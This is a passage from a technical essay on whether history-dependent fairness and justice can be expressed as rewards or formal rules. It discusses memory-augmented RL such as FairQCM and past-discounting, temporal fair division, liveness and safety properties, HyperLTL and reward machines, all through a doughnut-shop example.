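In the doughnut shop, the state lists who is at the counter but not who has already eaten. Memory augmentation adds a summary of the past. It consists of a finite set of memory states, a starting memory, and an update rule μ:

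mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The new memory depends only on the old memory, the action and the next state. The learner treats the pair (s, m) as its state, which doesn't change how customers come and go. If U depends only on this pair, the designer can score the status vector at each step, use that score as the reward, and use an ordinary algorithm to look for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward.

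Two theorems by Alamdari and colleagues together establish exactly when a finite memory can do this for U. They call a status function value-regular if it has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that receive it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

By the first theorem, every value-regular status function can be computed with finite memory. In the proof, the memory consists of the states of automata that run in parallel, one for each possible value. At any moment, exactly one automaton accepts the history, and it is the one for the current value.

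The second theorem shows that no finite memory works for any other status function. If a finite memory does work, each pair (s, m) fixes one value of U, so U has only finitely many values. The pairs can then serve as the states of the automata that recognise those values.

The one-bit record of whether every step so far was permitted is value-regular if there are finitely many situations and the current situation alone determines which steps are permitted. A record of which customer the server last served is also value-regular. A running total is not, because it can grow without limit.

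A less obvious failure is a status function that reports only whether A is ahead, B is ahead or the two are level. It has just three values, but no fixed amount of memory is enough to compute it, because telling when B has caught up is like telling when the thief in the discussion of rectification has repaid every doughnut.

In practice, most processes end, so a finite memory can hold the full tally. In a hundred rounds, for example, no customer can receive more than a hundred doughnuts. But with five customers there are nearly 97 million possible tallies, and a learner that must try each one separately will take a very long time.

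### Learning from tallies that never happened

Alamdari and colleagues designed FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) to reduce this burden. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. FairQCM also learns from tallies that the server did not have.

Suppose A has had three doughnuts and B one, and the server gives the next to A, making the tally 4 to 1. The tally doesn't affect who comes to the counter next, so the program can work out what would have happened with a different one. If the tally had been 5 to 1, it would have become 6 to 1, the same people would have come next, and the program can calculate the reward from the formula. FairQCM adds such imagined steps to the training data without serving any more doughnuts.

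The program must choose the imagined tallies before it sees the outcome of the real action. If it added extra copies only after lucky outcomes, it would overestimate how often those outcomes occur. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the lookup-table version converges to the correct estimates if the program follows this rule and the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration hold.

Their main doughnut simulation has five customers, each at the counter with probability 0.8 in every one of a hundred rounds. If the server picks someone who is absent, the doughnut goes to waste. After each successful round the reward is

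log(U₁ + 1) + log(U₂ + 1) + … + log(U₅ + 1)

where Uᵢ is the number of doughnuts that customer i has had so far. After a wasted doughnut it is 0. A first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69 and a tenth raises it by about 0.10, so the formula favours customers who have had few.

Each method ran ten times for 1,000 episodes. FairQCM accumulated more Nash welfare than the other methods, including a learner that stored the same full tally, one that stored only how far each customer was ahead of the worst-off, and a recurrent neural network that learned its own summary of the past. The recurrent network did better than some of the learners with hand-made memories and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

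FairQCM and the full-tally learner remember exactly the same information, so better memory can't explain the difference between them. In the neural-network version, though, FairQCM also kept 6,400 past experiences for training, compared with 400 for the full-tally learner, and learned from them in larger batches. FairQCM also did better in a smaller test with three customers and twelve rounds. That test is cleaner evidence because it used a lookup table, which involves no stored experiences or batches.

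The second simulation models a bank with four potential borrowers, two in group A and two in group B. An applicant's credit score is the probability that they will repay. It starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B, and it rises by 0.1 after a repayment and falls by 0.1 after a default, but stays between 0.2 and 0.9. Over forty rounds, the bank should keep the number of loans to each group as equal as possible while making a profit margin of at least 10 percent. All the methods learned to reach the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness scores.

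However, this fairness measure counts every loan as a benefit, even one that ends in default and damages the borrower's credit. Because it counts loans by group, the score would also be the same if one member of group A received all the group's loans and the other none. The simulations show that an agent can learn to score well on a given history-based measure, but not that the measure is good.

### Forgetting on purpose

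Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object to perfect recall, their term for a memory that stores every agent's running total. The totals keep growing, so a learner keeps encountering situations unlike any it has seen. If each agent can receive up to 1 unit per step and the memory records totals in intervals of 0.1, then after 10,000 steps there are 100,000 possible totals per agent and 10⁵⁰ combinations for ten agents.

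Their alternative lets the past fade. If uᵢ(t) is what agent i receives at step t, the memory follows the rule

Zᵢ(t) = γZᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t)

where γ now discounts the past instead of the future. Something received k steps ago counts for γᵏ of its original value. With γ = 0 only the present step matters, and with γ = 1 the rule gives perfect recall. If no agent can receive more than u_max in one step, then for γ below 1

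Zᵢ(t) ≤ u_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max/(1 − γ)

With u_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the memory never exceeds 100, however long the process lasts. At the same resolution, it can take at most 1,000 values per agent. Ten agents still have up to 10³⁰ combinations, but this number no longer grows with time.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten agents and two indivisible resources per step. Eight agents valued a resource randomly between 0 and 1, and two advantaged agents always valued it between 0.8 and 1. An allocator that maximized only total value would keep giving resources to the advantaged pair. The reward therefore gave a weight of 0.9 to improvements in a social welfare function of the memories and 0.1 to the value produced at each step.

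Allocators with perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps they did no better than an allocator with no memory, while allocators with fading memories still learned fair policies. The best rate of forgetting depended on the welfare function. With Nash welfare, γ = 0.9 was enough, but γ = 0.99 worked better when the reward depended only on the worst-off agent. Kumar and Yeoh measured final inequality on the true, undiscounted totals, so an allocator could not score as fair merely by forgetting.

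These results show that an allocator with perfect recall learns slowly, but not that it can't learn. Every allocator trained for a million steps, or only 100 episodes when each lasts 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the weaker methods seemed to be catching up at the end. They also didn't test a memory of how far each agent is ahead of the worst-off. Such a memory would keep everything relevant to the reward based on the worst-off agent, and its entries would stay small as long as the allocation stayed roughly even.

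The environment also suits a fading memory, because the same two agents have the same advantage at every step, so recent steps are representative of the whole history. Suppose instead that the bias lasts only for the first thousand steps. After another thousand steps, γ = 0.99 gives the last of those early allocations a weight of about 0.00004. The allocator would treat the two groups evenly from then on and leave the original inequality in place.

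### What does a fading memory forgive?

Kumar and Yeoh's best argument for forgetting is that perfect recall can be unfair to people who were there first. Suppose the server gives out one doughnut per step and always tries to raise the lower remembered total. Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With perfect recall, Alice has 10 doughnuts and Bob has 0, so Bob gets the next ten. But Alice took nothing from Bob before he joined, and it is hard to see why she should now go without for ten steps.

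With γ = 0.9, the server remembers Alice's ten doughnuts as 6.51. Bob gets the next five, after which his remembered total is 4.10 and hers has fallen to 3.85. Alice gets the next doughnut, and they take turns from then on. Alice therefore keeps about half of her original lead in doughnuts received.

Suppose instead that Bob was at the shop from the start and the server refused to let him in. The doughnut counts are the same, so the server with fading memory again gives Bob five doughnuts in a row and then stops, but now Bob has a strong claim to the rest. Forgetting makes the server more reasonable in the first case and less reasonable in the second, because the counts don't record why Bob went without. A status function that counted only the rounds in which Bob was present and wanted a doughnut would separate the two cases without any forgetting.

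Kumar and Yeoh appeal to psychological research in which people become more willing to forgive a wrong as time passes. But it is normally the victim who forgives, often after an apology, and here the server lets Bob's claim lapse on his behalf. Waldron's argument that past injustice can be superseded doesn't support this either, because it requires a relevant change in circumstances, not just the passage of time. With γ = 0.9, an advantage loses 99 percent of its weight in 44 steps, so a server could favour a friend and then wait until the advantage barely counts. Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall matters in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where the purpose is to correct old disparities.

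Kumar and Yeoh consider every memory that multiplies the old vector of totals by a fixed matrix and then adds the new amounts. By a standard result in control theory, such a memory stays bounded for all bounded inputs only if repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks every vector towards zero. The influence of each past amount then fades towards zero too, so forgetting is unavoidable for bounded memories of this type. Other types of bounded memory can keep a coarse fact forever. For example, one bit can record that the server once locked Bob out, but it can't also record how many doughnuts he lost as a result.

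### Comparing applicants who arrive one at a time

Some kinds of fairness need a history because the people to compare don't arrive together. A company that sees one job applicant at a time can't tell from a single decision whether it hires men and women at the same rate. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a fairness notion as a function that takes a history and returns a number that is at most 0, where 0 means exact fairness.

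One such notion, statistical parity, is minus the absolute difference between the two groups' hiring rates. A company that hires three out of ten men and two out of ten women scores −0.1. Another, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison but only among qualified applicants. This comes closer to measuring who was due what, but the history must then include feedback on whether each decision was correct, and a real company rarely learns how good the people it rejected would have been. Cimpean and colleagues could supply this feedback because they used a simulator.

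They also measured individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Measuring it involves comparing every pair of applicants, and a history of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs. To limit the computation, they used only a sliding window of recent decisions, or gave older decisions less weight and eventually dropped them.

The choice of window also matters, because decisions that are fair over one window can be unfair over a longer or shorter one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company in two waves, each with 50 men and 50 women. The company hires 25 men and no women from the first wave, then 25 women and no men from the second. Over all 200 decisions, both groups have a hiring rate of 25 percent, so the score is a perfect 0, but each wave on its own scores −0.5.

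In their hiring simulation, Cimpean and colleagues trained an agent to build a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. Window size made little difference to the group fairness measures, but longer windows let the agent find policies with higher individual fairness at the same or better performance. In a second simulation, an agent had to detect credit card fraud without burdening customers from one continent more than those from another. There, window size changed the available trade-offs between performance and all the fairness measures. So at least in some settings, how far back the window extends has a large effect on what the agent learns.

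### Even totals without turn-taking

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a case in which nobody hands out the goods. In their Honey-Jar Game, two to ten agents repeatedly race for one valuable spot. An agent that gets there alone receives 100 points, agents that tie receive much less, and if everyone arrives together they get nothing. The best arrangement is for the n agents to take turns, so that each wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive episodes.

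Papadopoulos and colleagues measure how close a group comes to this by averaging two scores. One compares each agent's number of solo wins with an equal share. The other compares the agent's average wait between solo wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes, dividing the smaller by the larger. Each agent wins four times in both ABABABAB and ABBAABBA, but the first sequence scores 1 and the second 0.89. In the second, A waits an average of 4/3 episodes and B 4/5, while the ideal is 1.

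They then compared agents trained by ordinary Q-learning with agents that acted at random. The table shows the turn-taking score beside a conventional measure, the average total reward divided by the highest total reward.

| Number of agents | Evenness of rewards, trained | Evenness of rewards, random | Turn-taking, trained | Turn-taking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
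| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The trained agents are much worse at taking turns than agents that choose at random, even though they look almost perfectly fair when judged by their total rewards. Many of them stopped winning alone partway through training and never started again.

The turn-taking score counts only solo wins, so it also falls when agents keep colliding, even if no one waits longer than anyone else. Trained groups of five collected only 46 percent of the available reward, compared with 73 percent for random play. Part of the apparent unfairness is therefore a shared failure to collect rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only simple learners that store their estimates in a table, so more capable agents might do better. Still, an evaluator who looked only at how evenly rewards were shared would have missed this failure.

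This measure also conflicts with one of the scores from the vaccine example. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer ABABABAB to ABBAABBA because the waits are regular. If we add up how far each party is ahead of the average over time, ABBAABBA is perfect and ABABABAB is not, because only A is ever ahead. Regular turns let people plan, and reversing the order shares the advantage of going first. Both seem relevant to fairness, and which matters more depends on whether the people involved suffer more from uncertainty or from always being second.

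### Can a division be fair after every round?

The measures so far give degrees of fairness. Economists and computer scientists who study fair division often set a standard that an allocation either meets or fails, and ask whether any allocation can meet it.

A common fairness standard for indivisible goods is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. It allows you to prefer my bundle to yours only if removing a single item from mine would end your envy. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Elkind, Lam and colleagues, 2024) requires this after every round and calls it temporal EF1, or TEF1. If all doughnuts are equally good, ABAB and ABBA both pass. AABB fails after the second round, when A has two doughnuts and B has none, because B would still envy A if we took one away.

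For two agents, a TEF1 allocation always exists if the planner knows in advance which items will arrive and how much each agent values them. In 2019, He and colleagues proved this for goods, and Elkind and colleagues later extended it to chores. Their method gives each new chore to an agent who doesn't envy the other. If both agents come to envy each other, the planner swaps the chores they have received since the last moment without envy, and each then prefers their own chores. The planner makes these swaps while planning, before anyone has done any work.

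With three agents, a TEF1 allocation is no longer guaranteed to exist, even if the planner knows everything in advance. An example by He and colleagues has 23 goods, and every possible allocation of them breaks EF1 after some round. Elkind and colleagues show that deciding whether a given case has a TEF1 allocation is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. Even with two agents, TEF1 can conflict with efficiency, because in some cases every TEF1 allocation could be replaced by another that makes one agent better off and neither worse off.

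A planner who can't see the future can't guarantee EF1 even at the end, and envy can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. But according to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Choi and Li proved that she can always achieve TEF1 if the same goods arrive every day and she can store them for half as many rounds as there are agents.

If an injustice requires someone who could have met the claim, then a history that fails TEF1 doesn't show that the planner wronged anyone, because the impossibility result means she may have had no way to satisfy it. We would also have to know which other allocations were open to her. With a graded score, we can still identify the least unfair of the available histories, even when none satisfies TEF1.

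### Who wronged whom?

Nearly all of these measures start from a record of what each party received and depend much less on what each party did. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, describe three simulated predators that chase a single prey and earn more the closer they stay to it. One predator hangs back for part of the chase and rejoins near the end. The predators' total rewards can still be close enough that a standard index of evenness looks normal, although this predator contributed little to the capture. Someone who thinks rewards should depend on effort would say the other two received less than they deserved.

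The two refusals from the beginning of this report raise a harder problem, because they differ only in whether B got the first doughnut by lying. If U counts only doughnuts, it leaves out the lie and returns the same numbers for both histories at every step, so they get the same score under every filter and aggregation function.

Alamdari and colleagues allow U to depend on anything in the history, so a designer could include lies and broken promises. Molnar and colleagues did something similar for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by measuring how rarely a player is the one to end mutual cooperation. But reducing a list of wrongs to one balance per person can lose essential information. Suppose A steals a doughnut from B, B steals one from C, and C steals one from A. Every balance is zero, as if nobody had stolen anything, even though each person has a complaint against the one who stole from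 them.

To keep track of such complaints, the record needs an entry for each ordered pair of people, or six entries for three people and twenty for the five doughnut customers. Before anyone can compute a score from these entries, someone has to decide which acts count as wrongs and create an entry, and which count as repairs and remove it. For example, A can settle a debt to B by apologising and giving the doughnut back, but not by giving a doughnut to C.

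## Can justice be stated as a rule that every history must satisfy?

A rule separates the histories that satisfy it from those that don't, without ranking them as a score does. In computer science, *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, 1981) defined a rule called "justice" for concurrent programs, in which several processes work on shared data and a scheduler picks which process moves next.

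One of their examples has two processes. The first loops while a variable is true, and the second sets the variable to false, which ends the program. If the scheduler always picks the first process, the program runs forever. To prove that the program ends, we have to assume that the scheduler doesn't neglect the second process forever. Lehmann and colleagues defined three versions of that assumption.

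### Three ways of not neglecting someone

The doughnut server can play the scheduler and the customers can play the processes, if the shop stays open forever. A process is "enabled" when it is able to move, which here means that the customer is at the counter. The three requirements are then:

- Impartiality: every customer gets infinitely many doughnuts.
- Justice, or weak fairness: every customer who is always at the counter from some point on gets infinitely many doughnuts.
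- Strong fairness: every customer who is at the counter infinitely often gets infinitely many doughnuts.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses them briefly. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". GF p therefore means that p happens infinitely often, because at every moment another p is still to come. FG p means that p is true without interruption from some moment on. Let w stand for "B is at the counter" and d for "B gets the doughnut", and let the arrow mean "if … then". If the server serves only people who are present, the formulas in Wahl, in *Fairness and Liveness*, become

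impartiality: GF d

justice: FG w → GF d

strong fairness: GF w → GF d

and the same must hold for A. Three endless histories show how the requirements differ.

| History | Impartial? | Just? | Strongly fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the first doughnut and leaves for good, and A gets all the others | No | Yes | Yes |
| B is at the counter every second round, and A gets every doughnut | No | Yes | No |
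| B is at the counter every round, and A gets every doughnut | No | No | No |

Impartiality is too strict because it rules out the first history, in which nobody wrongs B. Lehmann and colleagues found it inadequate for a similar reason, because a process that has finished its work can't run again, which isn't the scheduler's fault.

In the second history, justice requires too little. The same thing happens in real programs when two processes need a lock that only one can hold at a time. If one keeps releasing and retaking the lock, the other may wait forever. The scheduler still counts as just, because the waiting process was never continuously able to move. Strong fairness rules this out. Wahl notes that processes are seldom continuously able to move in practice, so weak fairness often requires nothing.

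Lehmann and colleagues say that every impartial history is also strongly fair. Wahl disagrees, but only because his scheduler can pick a process that cannot move. A server who called B's name only when B was out would be impartial in Wahl's sense, even though B would never get any food.

Technical justice rules out permanent neglect but allows inequality. Suppose B is at the counter every round and the server gives B one doughnut in every thousand. B gets infinitely many doughnuts, so this history satisfies all three requirements. They are also satisfied if A gets one doughnut before B's first, two more before B's second, three more before B's third, and so on. By the time B has had 1,000 doughnuts, A has had 500,500, and B's share keeps falling towards zero.

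That was enough for Lehmann and colleagues' purpose. Another of their programs finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One process subtracts the second number from the first whenever the first is larger, and the other process does the reverse. If the numbers are 6 and 4, only the first process can change them. When it runs, they become 2 and 4. The second process then makes them 2 and 2, and the program stops. Each subtraction lowers the sum of the numbers, and nothing raises it. The sum is always a positive whole number, so it can't keep falling forever, and the program must finish however long each process has to wait. But a customer cares how long the wait is.

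### What can a finite record prove?

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a rule, which they call a property, as the set of infinite histories that satisfy it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every history that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

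"No unprovoked harm" is a safety property. When A broke the promise to an honest B, the record up to that moment was enough to show the breach, and nothing A does later can undo it. "First come, first served" is also a safety property, because serving someone ahead of a person who arrived earlier breaks it immediately.

"Each customer gets a turn eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that no finite record can refute it. Even if A gets the first million doughnuts, B may still get the next one. A finite record can confirm that B has had one turn, but it can neither confirm nor refute that B will have infinitely many.

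Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety part of a rule P allows every history that never reaches a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. The liveness part allows every history that satisfies P or breaks the safety part. A history that satisfies both parts must therefore satisfy P. The second part is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued into a history that this part allows. Either some continuation satisfies P, or the beginning has already broken the safety part and every continuation is allowed.

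Any yes-or-no rule of justice consists of a prohibition (something must never happen) and a promise (something must eventually happen), though either may be trivial. Suppose A owes B a doughnut. The prohibition is that A must not eat another doughnut before repaying B, and the promise is that A will eventually repay. If A never eats another doughnut and never repays B, A keeps the prohibition and breaks the promise, but B can never prove the breach from the record so far, because A could still repay later.

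The two parts can also conflict. Suppose the server has four doughnuts, can't take any back, and must end with equal shares. After AAA the server has broken no prohibition, but equal shares are already impossible. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) calls a requirement a fairness property only if a server that has kept the prohibitions so far can always still meet the requirement without breaking them. By this definition, the promise of equal shares is not a fairness property for this shop.

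### Promises that nobody can catch you breaking

In *Position paper on "fairness"*, Dijkstra (1987) argued that computer scientists should give up fairness requirements. He called an obligation void if nobody can detect a failure to meet it. His example was a promise to think about you at least three times a week.

In Dijkstra's main example, a program repeatedly chooses between printing a zero and printing a one, and it stops after the one. The language definition requires it to print the one eventually. A programmer complains that the system always prints the one immediately, and the implementer replies that this was bad luck. After the programmer threatens to sue, the implementer makes the system print zeros forever. This breaks the contract, but the programmer cannot tell this by watching, because any finite run of zeros could still be followed by a one. Dijkstra concluded that fairness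 was unworkable and could be "ignored with impunity".

Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make it meaningless to require that a program terminate, since watching a program for a finite time can't show that it will never terminate. Lamport had already made this point in a parody, *EWD 1013*, which repeated Dijkstra's note with "termination" in place of "fairness".

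The reply succeeds against Dijkstra's general conclusion, because few programmers would give up proving that their programs finish. But Lamport later conceded much of the premise. In his 2000 paper, he called it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because real systems don't run forever. We want a program to finish within, say, a hundred years. Proving that it finishes eventually doesn't guarantee that, but it does rule out infinite loops without distracting assumptions about speed.

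I think the disagreement depends on what evidence someone has. Dijkstra's implementer knows he has broken the contract because he knows how his system works. Anyone who could read its code could prove it, but the programmer who sees only the output can't. If justice is about claims that one party can press against another, and B has only the record of who got what, B needs a rule with a deadline.

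### Adding a deadline

Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, call a schedule for two processes k-bounded if neither process ever moves more than k times in a row. If the processes are A and B and k = 2, ABBA is acceptable, but AAA is a breach that B can prove after three rounds. With k = 1, the processes must strictly alternate. Every such rule is a safety property, because any breach can be detected after finitely many rounds.

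If the rule requires only that some bound exist, without specifying it, it becomes a liveness property again, because any finite record fits some large enough bound. The rule still excludes the history in which B's waits keep growing, but no finite part of that history is enough to establish the violation.

Alur and Henzinger argue that real schedulers meet this stronger requirement anyway, provided they have finite memory and don't choose at random. Suppose both customers are always waiting and the server's memory has N possible states. If A gets N + 1 doughnuts in a row, the server must have started two of those rounds in the same state. It will then repeat everything it did between those rounds, and A will get every doughnut from then on. So if such a server always returns to B eventually, it can serve A at most N times in a row.

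If the server instead flips a fair coin every round, both customers will almost certainly be served infinitely often in an endless history. But A will also almost certainly be served in runs of every length, so B's wait will at some point exceed any fixed deadline. A rule with a deadline therefore rules out a procedure that many people would call perfectly fair.

A bound on waiting also allows a lot of inequality, since giving a customer only every thousandth doughnut satisfies the rule with k = 999. A rule that nobody may ever be more than one doughnut ahead limits inequality directly, and any violation shows up in a finite record. For two customers and equally good doughnuts, this rule is equivalent to requiring envy-freeness up to one item after every round. By contrast, "shares become equal in the long run" is a liveness property, because later rounds can always make up for a bad start.

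### Comparing a history with its mirror image

None of these rules requires the server to treat like cases alike. We can't tell from a record of who got the only doughnut whether the server flips a coin or always favours A, so we have to ask what other histories each kind of server could have produced.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on a whole set of histories. HyperLTL, a later extension of temporal logic, expresses many of them with two further symbols. ∀τ means "for every history τ" and ∃τ means "for some history τ". One way to require equal treatment of A and B is

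∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ G(A is served in τ₁ ↔ B is served in τ₂)

where ↔ means "exactly when". In words, for every history that the server can produce, it can also produce the history in which A and B have swapped names. The server who always favours A fails, because "A" is possible and "B" is not. The coin-flipper passes. So does the server who gives to whoever has had fewer and flips a coin when they are level, because its four possible histories form two mirrored pairs, ABAB with BABA and ABBA with BAAB.

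However, the formula does not account for probabilities. A server who gives the only doughnut to B with a probability of one in a thousand also satisfies it, because both histories are possible.

Another version compares every pair of histories and requires the server to serve a different customer in each if the customers arrived in opposite orders. The server who chose A on Monday for arriving first, and again on Tuesday for looking hungrier when B arrived first, breaks this rule, but both records are needed to show it. The server can reply that hunger matters too, so Tuesday was not just Monday with the names swapped. Someone has to decide which differences count before anyone can apply the rule, and that decision can't be derived from the logic. If being A counted as a relevant difference, the server could excuse any choice.

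Two records can be enough to refute the rule about pairs, but no number of records can refute the rule that a mirror image must be possible, because the missing history might still occur. To refute that rule, B would have to know how the server makes its decisions.

A single record of both Monday and Tuesday could reveal the inconsistency. But often the mirrored case never arises, and the complaint is then about what the server would have done if it had.

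### Training agents on such rules

*HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses HyperLTL to train teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. Here each τ stands for the behaviour of one agent rather than another run of the whole system.

In one example, a medical drone has to stay close to a firefighting drone until the firefighting drone reaches a certain grid cell. Each drone has two possible paths, and three of the four combinations meet this requirement. If the rule says every combination must work, it is satisfied only 75 percent of the time. But if each firefighting path only needs some medical path that works with it, the rule is always satisfied, because one medical path works with both. This "for every … there is some" form lets the medical drone adapt to the firefighting drone.

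HyPOLE turns the "there is some" part into a function that chooses one agent's behaviour in response to the others'. During training, the function can use information about all the agents. After training, each agent sees only its own observations, so a neural network learns to predict what the others are doing from those observations.

A yes or no would give the agents little to learn from, so HyPOLE replaces it with a graded score called robustness. "p and q" gets the lower of the two scores, and "p or q" gets the higher. "Always p" gets the lowest score that p has at any moment, and "eventually p" gets the highest. Standard learning algorithms then train the agents using this score as the reward at each step.

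Most of the tests used combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where the usual reward is for damage, kills and victory. In one of the hardest scenarios, 6 units face 24 enemies, and the formula encouraged the units to hold a narrow passage. The median win rate reached about 60 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for the same algorithm with the usual reward. In a noisier scenario with a medical unit, another algorithm won up to about 35 percent of the time with a formula and less than 10 percent without one. On some maps the formulas did no better than the usual reward. In one rescue scenario, the "there is some" form needed about 500,000 training steps, while the stricter form needed 800,000.

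These results show that agents can learn from rules that relate one agent's behaviour to another's, but not that they can learn justice, because the formulas describe tactics, not fairness. The formula for the narrow passage also included guidance on how to fight, which the usual reward did not, so some of the improvement probably came from that guidance rather than from the logic. The agents depended heavily on such guidance, and almost never won when Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of another formula that encouraged shooting at enemies.

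### What does a yes-or-no rule gain and lose?

The main advantage of a rule over a score is that no gain, however large, can make up for breaking it. If the server can take one doughnut from B to get two more for A, the total goes up. A designer can make the score count B's loss more heavily, but as long as it adds up weighted gains and losses, a large enough gain for A will outweigh the wrong to B. A rule against taking B's doughnut forbids the theft however much A gains, and it also forbids the circle of thefts that leaves everyone's balance at zero.

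HyPOLE's graded score keeps part of this advantage. If the treatment of A scores +5 and the treatment of B scores −3, the requirement to treat both well scores −3, however much better A does. But the agents maximise the expected total over many steps, so good moments can still make up for bad ones. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), keep the yes-or-no verdict and reward agents for making a yes likely. Even then, an agent may accept a higher risk of wronging B in one situation in return for a lower risk in another.

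A rule that a history either satisfies or breaks cannot show how unjust the history is. Stealing one doughnut and stealing fifty both break a rule against theft, and the rule does not distinguish between them. After the first theft, nothing the thief does can make the history satisfy the rule, so the rule also gives the thief no reason not to steal again.

One remedy is to write the repair into the rule, as many social norms do. "Every theft is eventually followed by repayment" always leaves a thief some way to comply. But this is a liveness property, so a thief can put off repayment forever and B can never prove a breach. If we add a deadline of ten rounds, B can prove a breach in the eleventh, but from then on the thief again has nothing to gain by repaying. This problem follows from Alpern and Schneider's definitions, under which a finite record proves a breach only if no continuation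 could satisfy the rule, so the thief can't repair any breach that B can prove.

A designer can avoid this by applying the rule to each interaction separately and counting the breaches. The thief then has a reason to stop, and fifty thefts count as worse than one. But unless the designer also decides how serious each breach is, stealing one doughnut on each of two days counts as worse than stealing fifty at once, because it involves two breaches instead of one.

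## If justice depends on the past, can it still be turned into a reward?

Justice that depends on the past can still be turned into a reward if the number of rounds is fixed. The state contains the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last round, when it equals the verdict on the complete history. The verdict might be a fairness score, or 1 for just and 0 for unjust. Because all complete histories have the same length, discounting shrinks every final reward by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. An agent that maximises its expected return will therefore also maximise the expected verdict.

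This construction works whatever the verdict depends on, as long as the record includes it. That can include lies, broken promises and offers that someone could have made but didn't. But somebody must already be able to judge every possible history, because the construction only transfers a theory of justice to an agent and doesn't supply one.

Storing the full history also makes the number of states very large. With two customers and 20 rounds there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and a learner that treats each one as a separate state will hardly ever see the same one twice. If the verdict depends only on how many doughnuts A has had, the state can hold that count instead, which has just 21 possible values. To rank ABBA above AABB, the designer has to store a little more, such as the count and the sum of the gaps so far.

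A single reward at the end also makes it hard for the learner to tell which of its twenty decisions mattered. The designer can instead give a reward after every round equal to the change in the score. Suppose the score is minus the gap between the two customers. ABBA then gives rewards of −1, +1, −1 and +1, for a total of 0, and AAAB gives −1, −1, −1 and +1, for a total of −2. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel and the total equals the final score.

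### Just enough memory

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, a finite automaton that keeps only the part of the past that the reward depends on. It reads a sequence of labels, which are events the designer has chosen to mark, and outputs a reward after each one.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, give the example of an agent that searches a grid for ore. It must find equipment, then mine gold or platinum, then take the ore to a market, avoiding traps throughout. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but an agent that skips the equipment gets nothing. Five memory states are enough to track all this, however long the agent moves around the grid.

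The two refusals from the beginning of this report need only two memory states, which record whether B has lied to the server.

| Memory | Event | New memory | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has been honest | B lies to the server | B has lied | 0 |
| B has been honest | A refuses B | B has been honest | −1 |
| B has lied | A refuses B | B has lied | 0 |

Every other event gives a reward of 0 and leaves the memory unchanged. The reward is Markovian once the state includes the memory. If the learner knows the machine, it can also learn from memory states it wasn't in, as FairQCM does with tallies.

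A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't track a debt that may grow without limit. Someone also has to provide the labels. If nothing in the shop detects lies, the machine stays in its starting state and penalizes A for both refusals.

An agent can sometimes infer the machine from the rewards it receives, but Corazza and colleagues point out that earlier methods assumed noise-free rewards. With noisy rewards, either no machine fits the agent's experience or the agent learns a huge one that fits the noise. In their version, each step of the machine outputs a range of possible rewards, and the agent looks for the smallest machine consistent with what it has seen. This would matter if the rewards came from human judges, who may score the same history differently on different days. However, the method needs a known limit on the noise, and it can fail if the noise hides the difference between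 two verdicts.

### What a reward can't do without memory

So far the designer has been free to enlarge the state. Abel and colleagues studied the case where the state is fixed and the reward can depend only on the current step.

Suppose the server gives out two doughnuts, one per round, and the state records only which round it is. Giving one to each customer is acceptable, and giving both to the same customer isn't. Let r₁(A) be the reward for giving A the first doughnut, r₂(B) the reward for giving B the second, and so on. The returns are then:

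AB: r₁(A) + γr₂(B)

BA: r₁(B) + γr₂(A)

AA: r₁(A) + γr₂(A)

BB: r₁(B) + γr₂(B)

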